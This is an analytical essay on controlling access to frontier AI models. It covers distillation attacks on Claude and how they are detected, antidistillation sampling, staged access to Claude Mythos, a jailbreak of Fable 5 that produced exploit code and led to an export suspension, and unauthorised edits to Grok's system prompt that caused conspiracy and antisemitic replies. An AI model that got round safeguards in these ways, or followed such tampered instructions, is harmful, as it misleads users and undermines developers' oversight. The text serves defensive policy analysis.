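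A teacher model's safeguards also limit what a student model can learn. Javaheri and colleagues relay Anthropic's report that Fable 5's safeguards against cyberattack requests stopped a rival from using Fable's answers to improve its own model's cyber skills. A distiller can therefore copy a closed model's general coding ability more easily than its most dangerous specialist knowledge. This is only partly reassuring, because a model that is very good at ordinary programming is also useful for finding flaws in programs.

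### Checking accounts and limiting their use

The simplest defence is to find out who the customers are. Anthropic strengthened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the categories it says distillers used most often to set up fraudulent accounts. It has not reported how many such accounts the new checks stopped. The checks burden students and small companies, who have to provide documents and wait for approval, and people with a good reason not to give their names. They also do little against a reseller that recruits real people to open accounts. Developers vet customers much more thoroughly for their restricted models, but could hardly do so for every chatbot user.

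Rate limits, which cap how much each account can use, would probably not have helped much. By Anthropic's figures, 24,000 accounts made 16 million exchanges, an average of only about 670 each, which a programmer with a coding agent could reach in ordinary work. Even with a limit of 100 exchanges a day per account, the accounts together could have reached 16 million in a week.

A distiller may need much less data anyway. According to the ai.rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if it yields roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and a real improvement on high-risk tests of coding, cyberattack or biology skills. Ten thousand transcripts is less than one for each of the 24,000 accounts.

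Looking for accounts that act together is more promising. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks the model to be an expert data analyst with "complete and transparent reasoning". One such request is harmless, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts suggest that somebody is collecting training data. Anthropic says DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and synchronised their requests. The agencies advise companies to look for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage and for subscriptions with as much traffic as a whole business. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) adds continuous use without the breaks a person would take.

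Nobody has published detection or false-alarm rates for these systems. Anthropic discovered MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, but attributes more than 13 million exchanges to that campaign. Javaheri and colleagues think existing systems probably detect most campaigns only in hindsight.

False alarms are the main drawback, and even a good detector can produce many of them. Suppose a company has 10 million accounts, of which 24,000 are fraudulent, and its detector flags 90 per cent of the fraudulent accounts and 1 per cent of the honest ones. These rates and the total are invented. The detector would flag 21,600 fraudulent accounts and 99,760 honest ones, so 82 per cent of the flagged accounts would be honest. A developer who leaves an agent running overnight may look suspicious for the same reasons as a distiller. Evidence that links many accounts, such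 as a shared payment card, should reduce mistakes, although students at one university may also share a network and exercises.

A customer whose account is flagged can provide identification if the company asks for it. But the agencies also recommend subtly altering responses, and according to Help Net Security, companies can send suspected distillers to a weaker model without telling them. No published measurements show how much these measures slow distillation. An honest researcher could pay for one model and receive answers from another without knowing to complain. Secret changes are reasonable only after a human has confirmed that an account belongs to a distillation campaign, and customers should be able to ask whether the company has restricted their account.

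### Making the answers less useful to a student

Another approach is to change what every customer receives. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already hide their models' full reasoning and show a summary instead. The summary omits many of the steps that make a trace valuable to a distiller, but honest users lose those steps too. Programmers are less likely to see where the model misunderstood a request, and outside safety researchers have less material for studying how it reaches harmful decisions. Summaries can also keep passwords and other sensitive details in the hidden reasoning from reaching users.

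Hidden reasoning also needs its own protection. In *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals*, Townsend (2026) reported in October that researchers had found a flaw in how OpenAI handled reasoning traces, which could have made distillation cheaper.

Some researchers leave the reasoning visible and try to make it bad training material. In antidistillation sampling, Savani and colleagues change how the teacher chooses each token. They use a small model as a stand-in for the unknown student and estimate, for every possible next token, whether training on it would make the stand-in better or worse at a chosen task. The teacher then picks tokens with a probability proportional to

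exp(log *p*(token)/*τ* + *λ*Δ),

where *p* is the teacher's own probability for the token, *τ* controls how random its choices are, and Δ is the estimated harm to the student. The developer sets *λ* to decide how much that harm counts.

Suppose the teacher is choosing between two words, with probabilities of 60 and 40 per cent, and *τ* is 1. If the first word has no effect on the student and *λ*Δ is 1 for the second, the second word's weight rises from 0.4 to 0.4 × *e*, or about 1.09, and the teacher now chooses it 64 per cent of the time. Both words are plausible, so a reader may notice nothing, but over thousands of tokens these choices produce text that is poor training data for the student.

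Savani and colleagues tested this on maths problems, using a teacher with seven billion parameters and a student with three billion from a different model family. The teacher could still solve 70 per cent of the problems when training on its traces left the student worse than before distillation. When they instead made the teacher's choices more random, its accuracy had to fall to 20 per cent before its traces harmed the student as much.

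*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) describes a method that rewrites a teacher model's reasoning traces after the model has produced them. Student models trained on the rewritten traces scored about 10 per cent on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, which is close to random guessing. Replacing only 30 tokens in each trace had limited effect.

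These methods can damage the reasoning that honest users read. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) describes protected models that give the correct final answer but spoil the steps before it. That would be particularly bad for a pupil using the model to learn algebra, who, like the student model, learns from the steps. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* tries to avoid this by removing the model's remarks to itself, which contain little information for a person but include many of the poorly predicted tokens that drive a student model's learning.

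Javaheri and colleagues found that the protection provided by moderately altered or summarised reasoning largely disappeared when the student was trained further. They tested antidistillation sampling at three strengths, which cut the teacher's performance by 10, 30 and 86 per cent. Only the strongest did lasting harm to the student, and they thought even a 10 per cent loss would probably be too much for a commercial product. Their students had at most three billion parameters and they tested only maths, so the result may not hold for much larger models or other work. The finding is still a serious problem for these defences, because a company that wants to build a leading model will probably keep training it after distillation.

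For most subjects, a developer cannot give a customer a complete and useful answer while keeping its content from a student model. Blocking answers makes sense in a few dangerous fields where most customers do not need them. In other fields, looking for coordinated accounts is a better use of effort, because it can leave the answers unchanged and, if the developer handles false alarms fairly, it burdens honest users less.

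### A normal technique, and a convenient argument

Distillation is an ordinary part of AI development. Anthropic itself calls it "widely used and legitimate" and notes that leading developers distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones. OpenAI has offered its customers distillation as a service. Chinese companies are also not the only ones to train on a competitor's answers without permission. Engadget reports that Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that his company xAI had used OpenAI's output to train its models.

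The companies reply that consent makes the difference. Someone who distils their own model, or pays for a service that allows it, deceives nobody, whereas the campaigns that Anthropic described used fraudulent accounts and broke its terms. The complaint is fair but concerns fraud and contracts more than safety. Such campaigns are also less clearly theft than American officials suggest. LawAI, a legal research organisation, points out that trade-secret law protects information that its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep secret, while anyone with an account can obtain ordinary answers. The best counterargument LawAI offers is that huge networks of proxy accounts may let a distiller learn more than a normal customer could.

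The safety argument is also convenient for the companies that make it. Many businesses prefer cheaper Chinese models to those of OpenAI and Anthropic, and in July 2026 dozens of start-ups urged the US government not to impose a broad ban or strict curbs on foreign models. Anthropic's post combines its warning about safeguards with an argument for limiting chip exports to China to preserve America's lead. Its terms forbid customers to use Claude to develop a competing model, even one with excellent safeguards. A rule designed purely for safety might instead allow distillation if the new model passed the same tests for dangerous behaviour as its teacher, and it would apply equally to an American company that skipped those tests.

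Anthropic has a product to protect, but its fear that somebody will build an equally capable agent that refuses nothing is also reasonable. That fear is a good reason for AI companies to block answers in the most dangerous fields and to share information about fraudulent account networks, which harm all of them. It is a weak reason to sanction a company when nobody has shown that distillation made its models less safe. Governments should publish tests of such models before restricting them on safety grounds, because tests can show whether the safeguards work regardless of where the training data came from.

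## Releasing a model to selected users: from LLaMA to Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic could look for distillers among its customers because every request to Claude passes through its servers. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can also decide who may use it and for what. Under staged access, the developer admits selected users first and widens access in steps. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview this way in April 2026 because it considered the model too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to give to the public. According to press reports, a group of outsiders was using it on the day of its release.

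### Using a model without holding it

Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, set out the theory behind such releases. He pointed out that a file of weights is both information that people can read and copy and a tool that they can use. A developer that shares the file gives away both, whereas under structured access the developer keeps the file and people use the tool by sending it requests.

The developer can then apply what Shevlane calls use controls, which limit what people do with the model as it stands. They include filters and procedures such as vetting customers, capping their requests and closing the accounts of people who break the rules. For example, a developer that does not want its model to diagnose illnesses can turn away customers who want a diagnosis tool and leave medicine in the training data. The developer also needs controls on modification and reproduction, so that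 nobody escapes these limits by changing the model or building another. It keeps the weights and training code private and watches for distillation.

Shevlane's main example was OpenAI's GPT-3, which approved customers could use only through an API. OpenAI allowed some uses, such as extracting keywords, banned others, such as spam, and decided case by case on sensitive ones, such as writing social media posts. It could enforce these rules because it could monitor requests, and it could change the rules at any time.

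Publishing an incomplete model does not give the same control as releasing it to selected users. Microsoft researchers worried about offensive answers from their chatbot DialoGPT, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. People who found a substitute for that code online had the whole chatbot, while others could not use it at all. Shevlane concluded that there is no "sweet spot" of knowledge that lets a person do only good things with a model.

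| | The user holds the weights | The user sends requests |
|---|---|---|
| Removing safeguards | The user can retrain the model or delete the filters | The user has to trick the model or the filters |
| Noticing misuse | The developer sees nothing | The developer can check its logs |
| Fixing a fault | Old copies keep it | The developer fixes it for everyone at once |
| Ending access | Impossible | The developer closes the account |
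| Privacy and independence | The user's data stays private and the model keeps working | The developer can read requests and withdraw the model |

### GPT-2 and LLaMA

OpenAI did release the weights in its first well-known staged release. In 2019 it published the smaller versions of its GPT-2 language model first, believing that they would write less convincing fake news, and published the largest that November. The delay gave people time to look for misuse, but OpenAI could not take back any version once it was published. Shevlane does not count GPT-2 as structured access, because users could modify whatever they downloaded. Size was also a crude way to limit harm, since the smaller models were generally worse at harmless tasks too.

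In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA language models to researchers, who had to apply for approval. Within about two weeks, someone had posted a copy online that anyone could download without Meta's permission.

If a developer sends a model's weights to 1,000 people and 999 of them guard their copies perfectly, the one leaked copy still makes the model available to everyone else. Finding the person who leaked it doesn't stop others from copying the file. If that person had instead shared a login to a model hosted by the developer, the developer could have closed the account, and the outsiders would have kept only the answers they had already collected.

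### Who received Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 as part of a programme to find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also gave access to the model to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

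The model had already found thousands of serious software flaws that the developers did not know about. One in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. An attacker with the same model could have found these flaws and used them before anyone fixed them.

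Partners were to use the model for defensive work, such as searching their own code and simulating attacks on their own systems, and to share what they learned where they could. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use, after which partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic had no plans to release Mythos Preview to the public. It wanted to develop stronger safeguards first and test them on a less dangerous model.

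On 2 June Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations to Project Glasswing, from over 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The company declined to name the new organisations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that they included NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency.

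### How outsiders got in through a contractor

Bloomberg reported on 21 April that members of a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview since the day Anthropic announced it. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), one of them worked for a contractor that did evaluation work for Anthropic, and the group used this person's credentials. Fortune (2026) reported that the group guessed the model's online location from information about Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had earlier obtained from Mercor, an AI training start-up.

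Bloomberg's report relied on one unnamed person, but that person showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. The group reportedly did not use the model for cyberattacks. The group still had access when Bloomberg published the report, two weeks after the launch.

Anthropic said it was investigating and had seen no sign that the activity had affected its own systems or extended beyond the contractor's. This early finding does not explain why nobody had noticed the group. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* blamed the practice of restricting a model through suppliers' systems rather than through technical controls. The criticism seems fair, because a contractor's login should work only from approved machines, and outsiders who guess an address should not be able to use it without such a login.

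Anthropic has since tightened its conditions for access. The organisations it added in June first had to meet its security requirements, though Anthropic did not present these as a response to the break-in. Companies that want to simulate attacks with its current models need managed credentials and a login method that resists phishing, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti*. Such measures work better against stolen passwords than against an authorised person who lets friends use his computer.

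Breaches also become more likely as a programme grows. In a hypothetical programme where each organisation has a 1 per cent chance per year of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one breach in a year would be about 40 per cent with 50 organisations and 87 per cent with 200. A developer that widens access should therefore expect some outsiders to get in. Its main advantage over Meta in 2023 is that it can shut them out again, though this helps little if it takes weeks to notice them.

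### One model with several sets of safeguards

By June Anthropic had developed filters it trusted enough to release Fable 5 to the public, but it kept the less restricted Mythos 5 for vetted partners. In October it merged Project Glasswing with a separate programme for security professionals. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels of access above the public one, each including Mythos 5.1 and the company's other leading models.

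| Access | Who can get it | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | Review code, fix known flaws, look for flaws in their own source code |
| Defense | Security teams, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers, individuals with a record of reporting flaws | Also investigate break-ins, analyse malware and confirm flaws |
| Red Team | Organisations only | Also simulate attacks on systems they have permission to test |
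| Specialized | A small group that Anthropic vets with the US government | Also test systems such as power grids, flight software and bank transfer networks |

Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports a test comparing these access levels. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5.5 ten challenges, each requiring it to plan and carry out a multi-stage cyberattack, with five attempts at each. With public access, the safeguards stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they stopped 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. With Red Team Access, they stopped none, and the model succeeded in 34.

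The model was the same each time, so the permissions alone raised its success rate from zero to 68 per cent. This is good evidence that the filters detect multistage attacks, but weaker evidence that they would stop a user who hides the purpose of each step. The result also shows how valuable a stolen Red Team login would be, although Anthropic still blocks some actions at that level, such as deploying ransomware.

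OpenAI similarly began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 to a limited set of organisations in its Daybreak security programme, with paying ChatGPT users to follow within days. Astra was the first model to reach the "critical" level in OpenAI's risk framework, meaning it can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human help. OpenAI therefore limited its strongest cyber functions to a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

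In November OpenAI added GPT-6 Cyber, a separate model trained for security work. Daybreak now has a Blue level for ordinary defensive work and a Red level for advanced testing, and even Red customers need separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber completed 95 per cent of the tasks on one test of remote attacks, while Astra with Blue access refused all of them. For the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, Blue approval does not reduce refusals.

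Some of OpenAI's rules limit the damage a careless customer can do. According to OpenAI's help page, reduced refusals stay off after approval until the customer's administrator enables them for particular staff or projects. A company approved for GPT-6 Cyber must also register the network addresses it will send API requests from, so a stolen key should not work elsewhere. Customers may not resell their access or build it into products for others.

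A separate model could be easier to guard, because OpenAI does not have to put the weights of GPT-6 Cyber in every data centre that serves the public. But this helps only a little when the public model, Astra, is itself at the critical level and a thief could try to train away its refusals.

Both companies have also looked for ways to help people without direct access. Since August, business customers have been able to scan their code with Mythos 5 through a product called Claude Security. They receive a list of flaws with suggested fixes, but cannot give the model their own instructions. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is much less risky, because a malicious customer cannot steer the model towards an attack. That is convincing as long as customers scan only their own code. A list of unfixed flaws in someone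 else's program would help an attacker even without instructions for exploiting them.

### Fine-tuning a model that stays on the developer's servers

Customers often want to change a model as well as use it. A law firm might want one that summarises contracts in the firm's style. When Shevlane wrote his chapter, OpenAI was planning to let customers fine-tune GPT-3. He suggested that developers could vet each change before making it.

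Before training, the developer can screen the examples that the customer uploads and reject a dataset that would train the model to give instructions for making weapons. After training, it can send the original and new versions the same standard set of harmful requests and compare their answers. If the original answers 2 out of 1,000 such requests and the new version answers 60, the developer can withhold the new version or train it further to refuse. This second check is necessary even when the data look harmless, because ordinary fine-tuning can accidentally weaken refusals.

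The developer can also restrict who may fine-tune, for example to businesses whose identity it has confirmed, and exclude its most dangerous models from the service. Filters and logs keep working on the modified model, and the developer can delete it if problems appear later.

These controls burden honest customers, who must show the developer data they may consider confidential and wait for the tests. Researchers have also found gaps in them. For a model with abilities like Mythos's, it is therefore safer to offer fine-tuning only to customers the developer has vetted individually, or not at all.

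### The 18-day suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department restricted both by sending Anthropic an "is-informed letter", a notice that a particular company needs a licence for certain exports. According to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, the licence requirement covered access by any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States.

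The letter took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone, although the letter did not order it to shut them down for Americans.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government did not publish the letter at the time, although the law firm Greenberg Traurig says an official confirmed that it existed. The reason for the letter is therefore known mainly from Anthropic and press reports. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described a possible jailbreak only verbally. Anthropic later said that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had worded requests so that Fable 5 identified several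 software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one.

Anthropic considered this minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had also set Fable 5's filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a person who got slightly past them would still be far from anything dangerous. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon researchers got no further than this safety margin.

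The company had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but it named the models it had compared, so others can repeat the test. The fix also suggests that the fault was limited, as Anthropic trained a new filter that, by its own figures, blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after the order according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Users regained access to Fable 5 the next day, but the new filter interrupted harmless coding work more often than the old one.

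To justify the order, Commerce cited its power to control emerging technologies and a rule against exports that might reach foreign military intelligence services. It had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or code, as a controlled technology, and it had long advised companies that using software over the internet was not an export if it transferred no code or technology. Congress was considering a bill to give Commerce authority over remote access, which suggests that Commerce may not have had that authority. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

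Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent process set out in law. It promised officials earlier access to its models for testing and quick notice of serious jailbreaks. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it also began drafting a scale for judging jailbreaks. The draft rates each jailbreak by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it permits, how easily someone could use it and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's comparisons are right, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first criterion. An agreed scale might have led to a fix within days instead of a worldwide shutdown.

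The suspension confirmed that a developer can withdraw a model from every user at once, which Meta could not do with LLaMA. It also showed that a developer that knows little about its users has difficulty withdrawing a model from only some of them. On 26 June the government exempted certain trusted partners from the restrictions on Mythos 5, so some vetted American organisations regained the more dangerous version before the public regained the safer one. Those organisations had still gone two weeks without a tool for finding flaws in critical systems because of a jailbreak in a version they did not need.

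### Who gets to defend themselves first

Staged access lets a few companies decide who can use the best security tools. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview. The first partners were mostly very large companies. Some of them sell security products, so access gave them an advantage over smaller rivals as well as a way to protect their own systems.

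It made sense to start with organisations such as Microsoft and the maintainers of Linux, because when they fix a flaw, they protect millions of people who will never use Mythos. But they cannot fix a program that a hospital wrote for its own use, or a mistake in how a small firm set up its network. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. By then it had admitted about 200 organisations, at most about 0.1 per cent of that number.

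Defenders who are given access can still find the safeguards frustrating. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many of them saw high refusal rates from all the leading models. In November, some researchers complained that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models without safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, relaying TechCrunch.

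Whether restricting a model keeps dangerous abilities from attackers depends on how good open-weight models are. If attackers can download a model that does everything the restricted one does, the restrictions hinder only people who obey them. If the restricted model is far better, the restrictions also keep its stronger abilities from attackers. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and said some might release them without safeguards. The case for strict limits on any particular ability therefore weakens with time, and developers should loosen those limits as soon as an unrestricted model can do the same work.

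Until then, the delay is useful only if defenders fix the flaws they find. Punto Informatico reports that Anthropic and 33 organisations that supplied data had found about 135,000 flaws, but developers had released just over 9,300 patches. That is about one patch for every 14 or 15 flaws, though a single patch can fix several. When announcing a further security programme on 8 October, Anthropic (2026) conceded that its partners' work had not yet reduced the risk enough. Giving thousands more people access to the model to search for flaws would not by itself clear the backlog of unpatched ones. Paying maintainers to check and fix flaws might do more, and Anthropic has set aside $35 million in credits for open-source projects.

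Shevlane anticipated the objection that structured access concentrates power. He replied that giving everyone the weights would let people use a model as they liked but would give them no say over how others use it. He also doubted that releasing the weights would benefit the weak most, since an employee cannot use a workplace surveillance system on the boss. His better answer was that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access. Without such rules, structured access leaves decisions about access to companies with products to sell.

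The present arrangements are incomplete. The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* notes that OpenAI's risk framework covers how capable a model is, not who may use it. OpenAI says it does consider an applicant's identity, intended use and ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely, but the last criterion favours large, well-known organisations. Anthropic involves the US government in decisions about its highest level. This gives a public authority a role, but offers little reassurance to a foreign electricity company after the June suspension.

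Some delay is justified for a model that can attack well-protected systems, and vetting users is a much better way to impose it than sending weights to people who promise not to share them. Developers could make vetting fairer without loosening the safeguards by publishing their criteria, giving reasons for refusals and letting applicants appeal to someone outside the company. Anthropic already gives organisations that apply for Red Team Access the lower Defense level while it reviews their applications, which may take a few weeks. It has suggested that an independent body might eventually take over large security projects of this kind, and that body could also hear appeals.

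## Changes made inside the company: Grok's system prompt

When a developer runs a model on its own servers, the developer or anyone in the company who can edit the right file can change the model's behaviour for every user within minutes. In 2025 this happened repeatedly to Grok, the chatbot that answers people on the social network X. Grok was developed by Elon Musk's company xAI, which has since become part of SpaceX. xAI blamed two of the incidents on unauthorised edits to Grok's instructions and another on a faulty code update. It also deliberately changed the instructions several times.

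### Why a few words can change every answer

The developer's software sends the system prompt to the model with every message, so an edit takes effect with the next reply, without retraining. The prompt is ordinary text, so people can write or edit it without knowing machine learning.

An edit's effects are hard to predict from its wording alone, because the model may apply a general instruction to subjects the author never thought of.

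xAI used this speed for a repair in July 2025, after users noticed that Grok 4 often looked up Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions, although nothing in its official instructions told it to. xAI added an instruction against this while "a fix to the underlying model" was still in the works, according to The Decoder (2025). A rule that made every edit wait for weeks would delay repairs like this one too.

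### The edits that xAI called unauthorised

In February 2025 users found a line in Grok 3's system prompt telling it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin confirmed this and said an employee had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" (Fortune, 2025). He added that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture. According to The Decoder (2025), reviewers missed the line before a larger update went live. xAI removed the line after users pointed it out.

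VentureBeat reported that a former xAI engineer asked whether people could really change Grok's prompt without review. The engineer was right to ask, because new employees will sometimes misjudge what a company wants, and a review should catch their mistakes.

Early on 14 May, someone changed the prompt again. Grok began to bring up "white genocide", a conspiracy theory about the killing of white South Africans, in replies to unrelated questions. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) describes one user who got such a reply after asking about a picture of a dog and another who had asked about a baseball player. When users objected, Grok apologised and then continued to write about South Africa.

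This time xAI had a review process for prompt changes, but admitted that someone had circumvented it. In a statement that VentureBeat printed at length, xAI said the edit had "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". The statement did not name the person or explain how they got around the review.

Outsiders have only xAI's word that the edit was unauthorised. Some observers were suspicious because Musk had often promoted claims of white genocide. However, the edit made Grok raise the subject when users asked about dogs, which made the product look ridiculous, so it seems more like one person's hasty work than a considered company decision.

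On 15 May Grok also questioned the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust, which it attributed to "mainstream" sources. The Decoder suggests that the unauthorised edit had told Grok to distrust mainstream narratives in general. But the prompt that xAI published that day contained a similar line, which Newsday quotes: "You do not blindly defer to mainstream authority or media." The approved text may therefore have contributed too, and if so, restoring it would not have fully solved the problem.

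### An authorised edit and a code update in July

xAI deliberately changed the prompt over the 4 July weekend. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X* (Czopek, 2025) reports that the new version instructed Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". According to Fortune (2025), Grok had to substantiate such claims and treat subjective viewpoints in the media as biased.

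After a separate code update went live late on 7 July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". According to the U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), Grok repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times within an hour. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports xAI's explanation that the update had accidentally brought back old instructions that affected how Grok interpreted posts on X. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI temporarily disabled the bot.

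| Change in 2025 | Authorised, according to xAI? | Step that failed |
|---|---|---|
| February: ignore certain sources about Musk and Trump | No | The employee asked nobody, and reviewers reportedly missed the line |
| 14 May: a set response on South Africa | No | Someone circumvented the review |
| 4 July weekend: allow "politically incorrect" claims | Yes | None, since xAI wanted the change |
| 7 July: code update brings back old instructions | xAI did not intend to restore them | No check before release caught them |

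It is unclear how much each July change contributed. xAI blamed the old instructions, but it also withdrew the "politically incorrect" line for about a week. That line had been in use for days before the worst posts, and xAI later restored it, which supports the company's explanation. The authorised edit may still have contributed, because the two sets of instructions may have been much worse together than either was alone.

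### How well xAI's remedies worked

After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. The July failure came less than two months later.

Stricter review of the prompt would not have stopped it, because the old instructions came in through other code. A company has to review everything that can add text to the prompt, including programs whose developers may not think they are writing instructions for a model.

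xAI had said that its monitoring team would respond to problems that automated systems missed, yet the update stayed live for 16 hours. Either the team did not recognise the problem quickly or it lacked the authority to switch Grok off. Monitoring a public chatbot is difficult, but the same antisemitic phrase repeated a hundred times an hour is one of the easier problems to detect.

Publishing the prompts has done more good. Czopek and other journalists could quote the authorised July edit because xAI had put it in an online repository. Willison (2025) used the same repository to follow the repairs in mid-July. In one of them, xAI told Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity, after Grok had searched the web for its surname and answered "Hitler".

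But nobody outside xAI can verify that the published prompt is the one in use. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison noted that wording that xAI blamed for the July posts appeared nowhere in the history of its published prompts. He also pointed out that employees updated the repository by hand, and suggested that xAI publish each new prompt there automatically. That would prevent accidental omissions, but a company could still deliberately publish one prompt and run another.

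Asking the chatbot for its prompt is not a reliable test either. A model can misquote its instructions, and a developer can tell it to withhold them. One user reported that Grok 4 Heavy refused to show its prompt, but Willison later thought this might have been a display fault. Outsiders can run the published prompt through the API and compare the answers with those of the public bot. A large difference would suggest a hidden instruction, but a different version of the model could also cause it. Attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about the software it is running, could provide stronger proof if the statement covered the prompt.

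Even a complete and accurate system prompt does not fully explain Grok's behaviour. The Decoder reports that Grok, when tested in April 2025, no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. Training or some other control may have caused the change. When Grok began to praise Musk extravagantly in November 2025, he said users had manipulated it with their questions, a claim that a published prompt alone could not confirm or refute.

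Most of xAI's competitors published less. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta did not disclose the prompts of their frontier systems. Anthropic published its chat prompts and promised to log changes, but left out descriptions of the model's tools. In 2026 Willison called Anthropic the only major AI lab to publish the prompts of its chat products, a claim that is hard to reconcile with xAI's pledge.

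### One edit and five controls

Software companies already have ways to protect important files from careless or dishonest changes. Suppose an employee at a company with good controls had proposed the February line about Musk and Trump.

The employee submits the line with a reason, and a second person must approve it. The reviewer sees only the words that would change, separate from any larger update, and should ask why two named people need special treatment. Like the two-person rules for weights and source code, this review works only if the reviewer is independent enough to say no.

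If the reviewer approves the line anyway, an automatic test puts the same questions to the model under the old prompt and the new one. Some questions should be about the subject of the edit. If Grok names Musk in 40 of 50 answers about misinformation under the old prompt but only 2 under the new one, the system stops the release and requires an explanation. Other questions should be unrelated to the edit, because the clearest sign of trouble in May was that Grok answered a question about baseball by talking about South Africa.

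The chance of catching a fault depends on the number of test questions, just as the chance of a leak depends on the number of employees. By the same formula, a test with 1,000 random questions has a 99 per cent chance of catching a fault that affects one answer in 200, but less than a 10 per cent chance of catching one that affects one in 10,000. The rarer fault would still produce about 100 bad answers a day in a bot that gives a million, so testing cannot replace monitoring.

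When an edit passes review, the release system computes a fingerprint of the prompt, a short code that changes if even one letter of the text changes, and signs it with a secret key that no engineer can use alone. The servers reject any prompt without a valid signature. If an employee skipped the review and typed the February line straight into the live file, the servers would keep using the last signed version. To prevent a repeat of July, the servers also have to check the instructions that other code adds just before the text reaches the model.

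A tamper-evident log records who proposed the line, who approved it and its test results. Each entry gets a code *h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁, entryₙ), where *H* is the fingerprint function and *h*ₙ₋₁ is the previous entry's code. Altering entry 40 later to hide the reviewer's name would change its code and every code after it. An administrator could recalculate all of these codes, so the company should regularly send the latest one to an outside auditor, who would notice that the new codes didn't match those already received. With such a log, xAI could have given an auditor good evidence of who made the May edit.

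Users may still find a problem that everyone else missed, as they did in February. The company then needs to restore the previous version within minutes, although this cannot undo what people have already read. One person on duty should be able to do this alone, since two people have already approved the older text. The rollback has to cover the surrounding code as well as the prompt. Restoring only the prompt would have left the July instructions in place.

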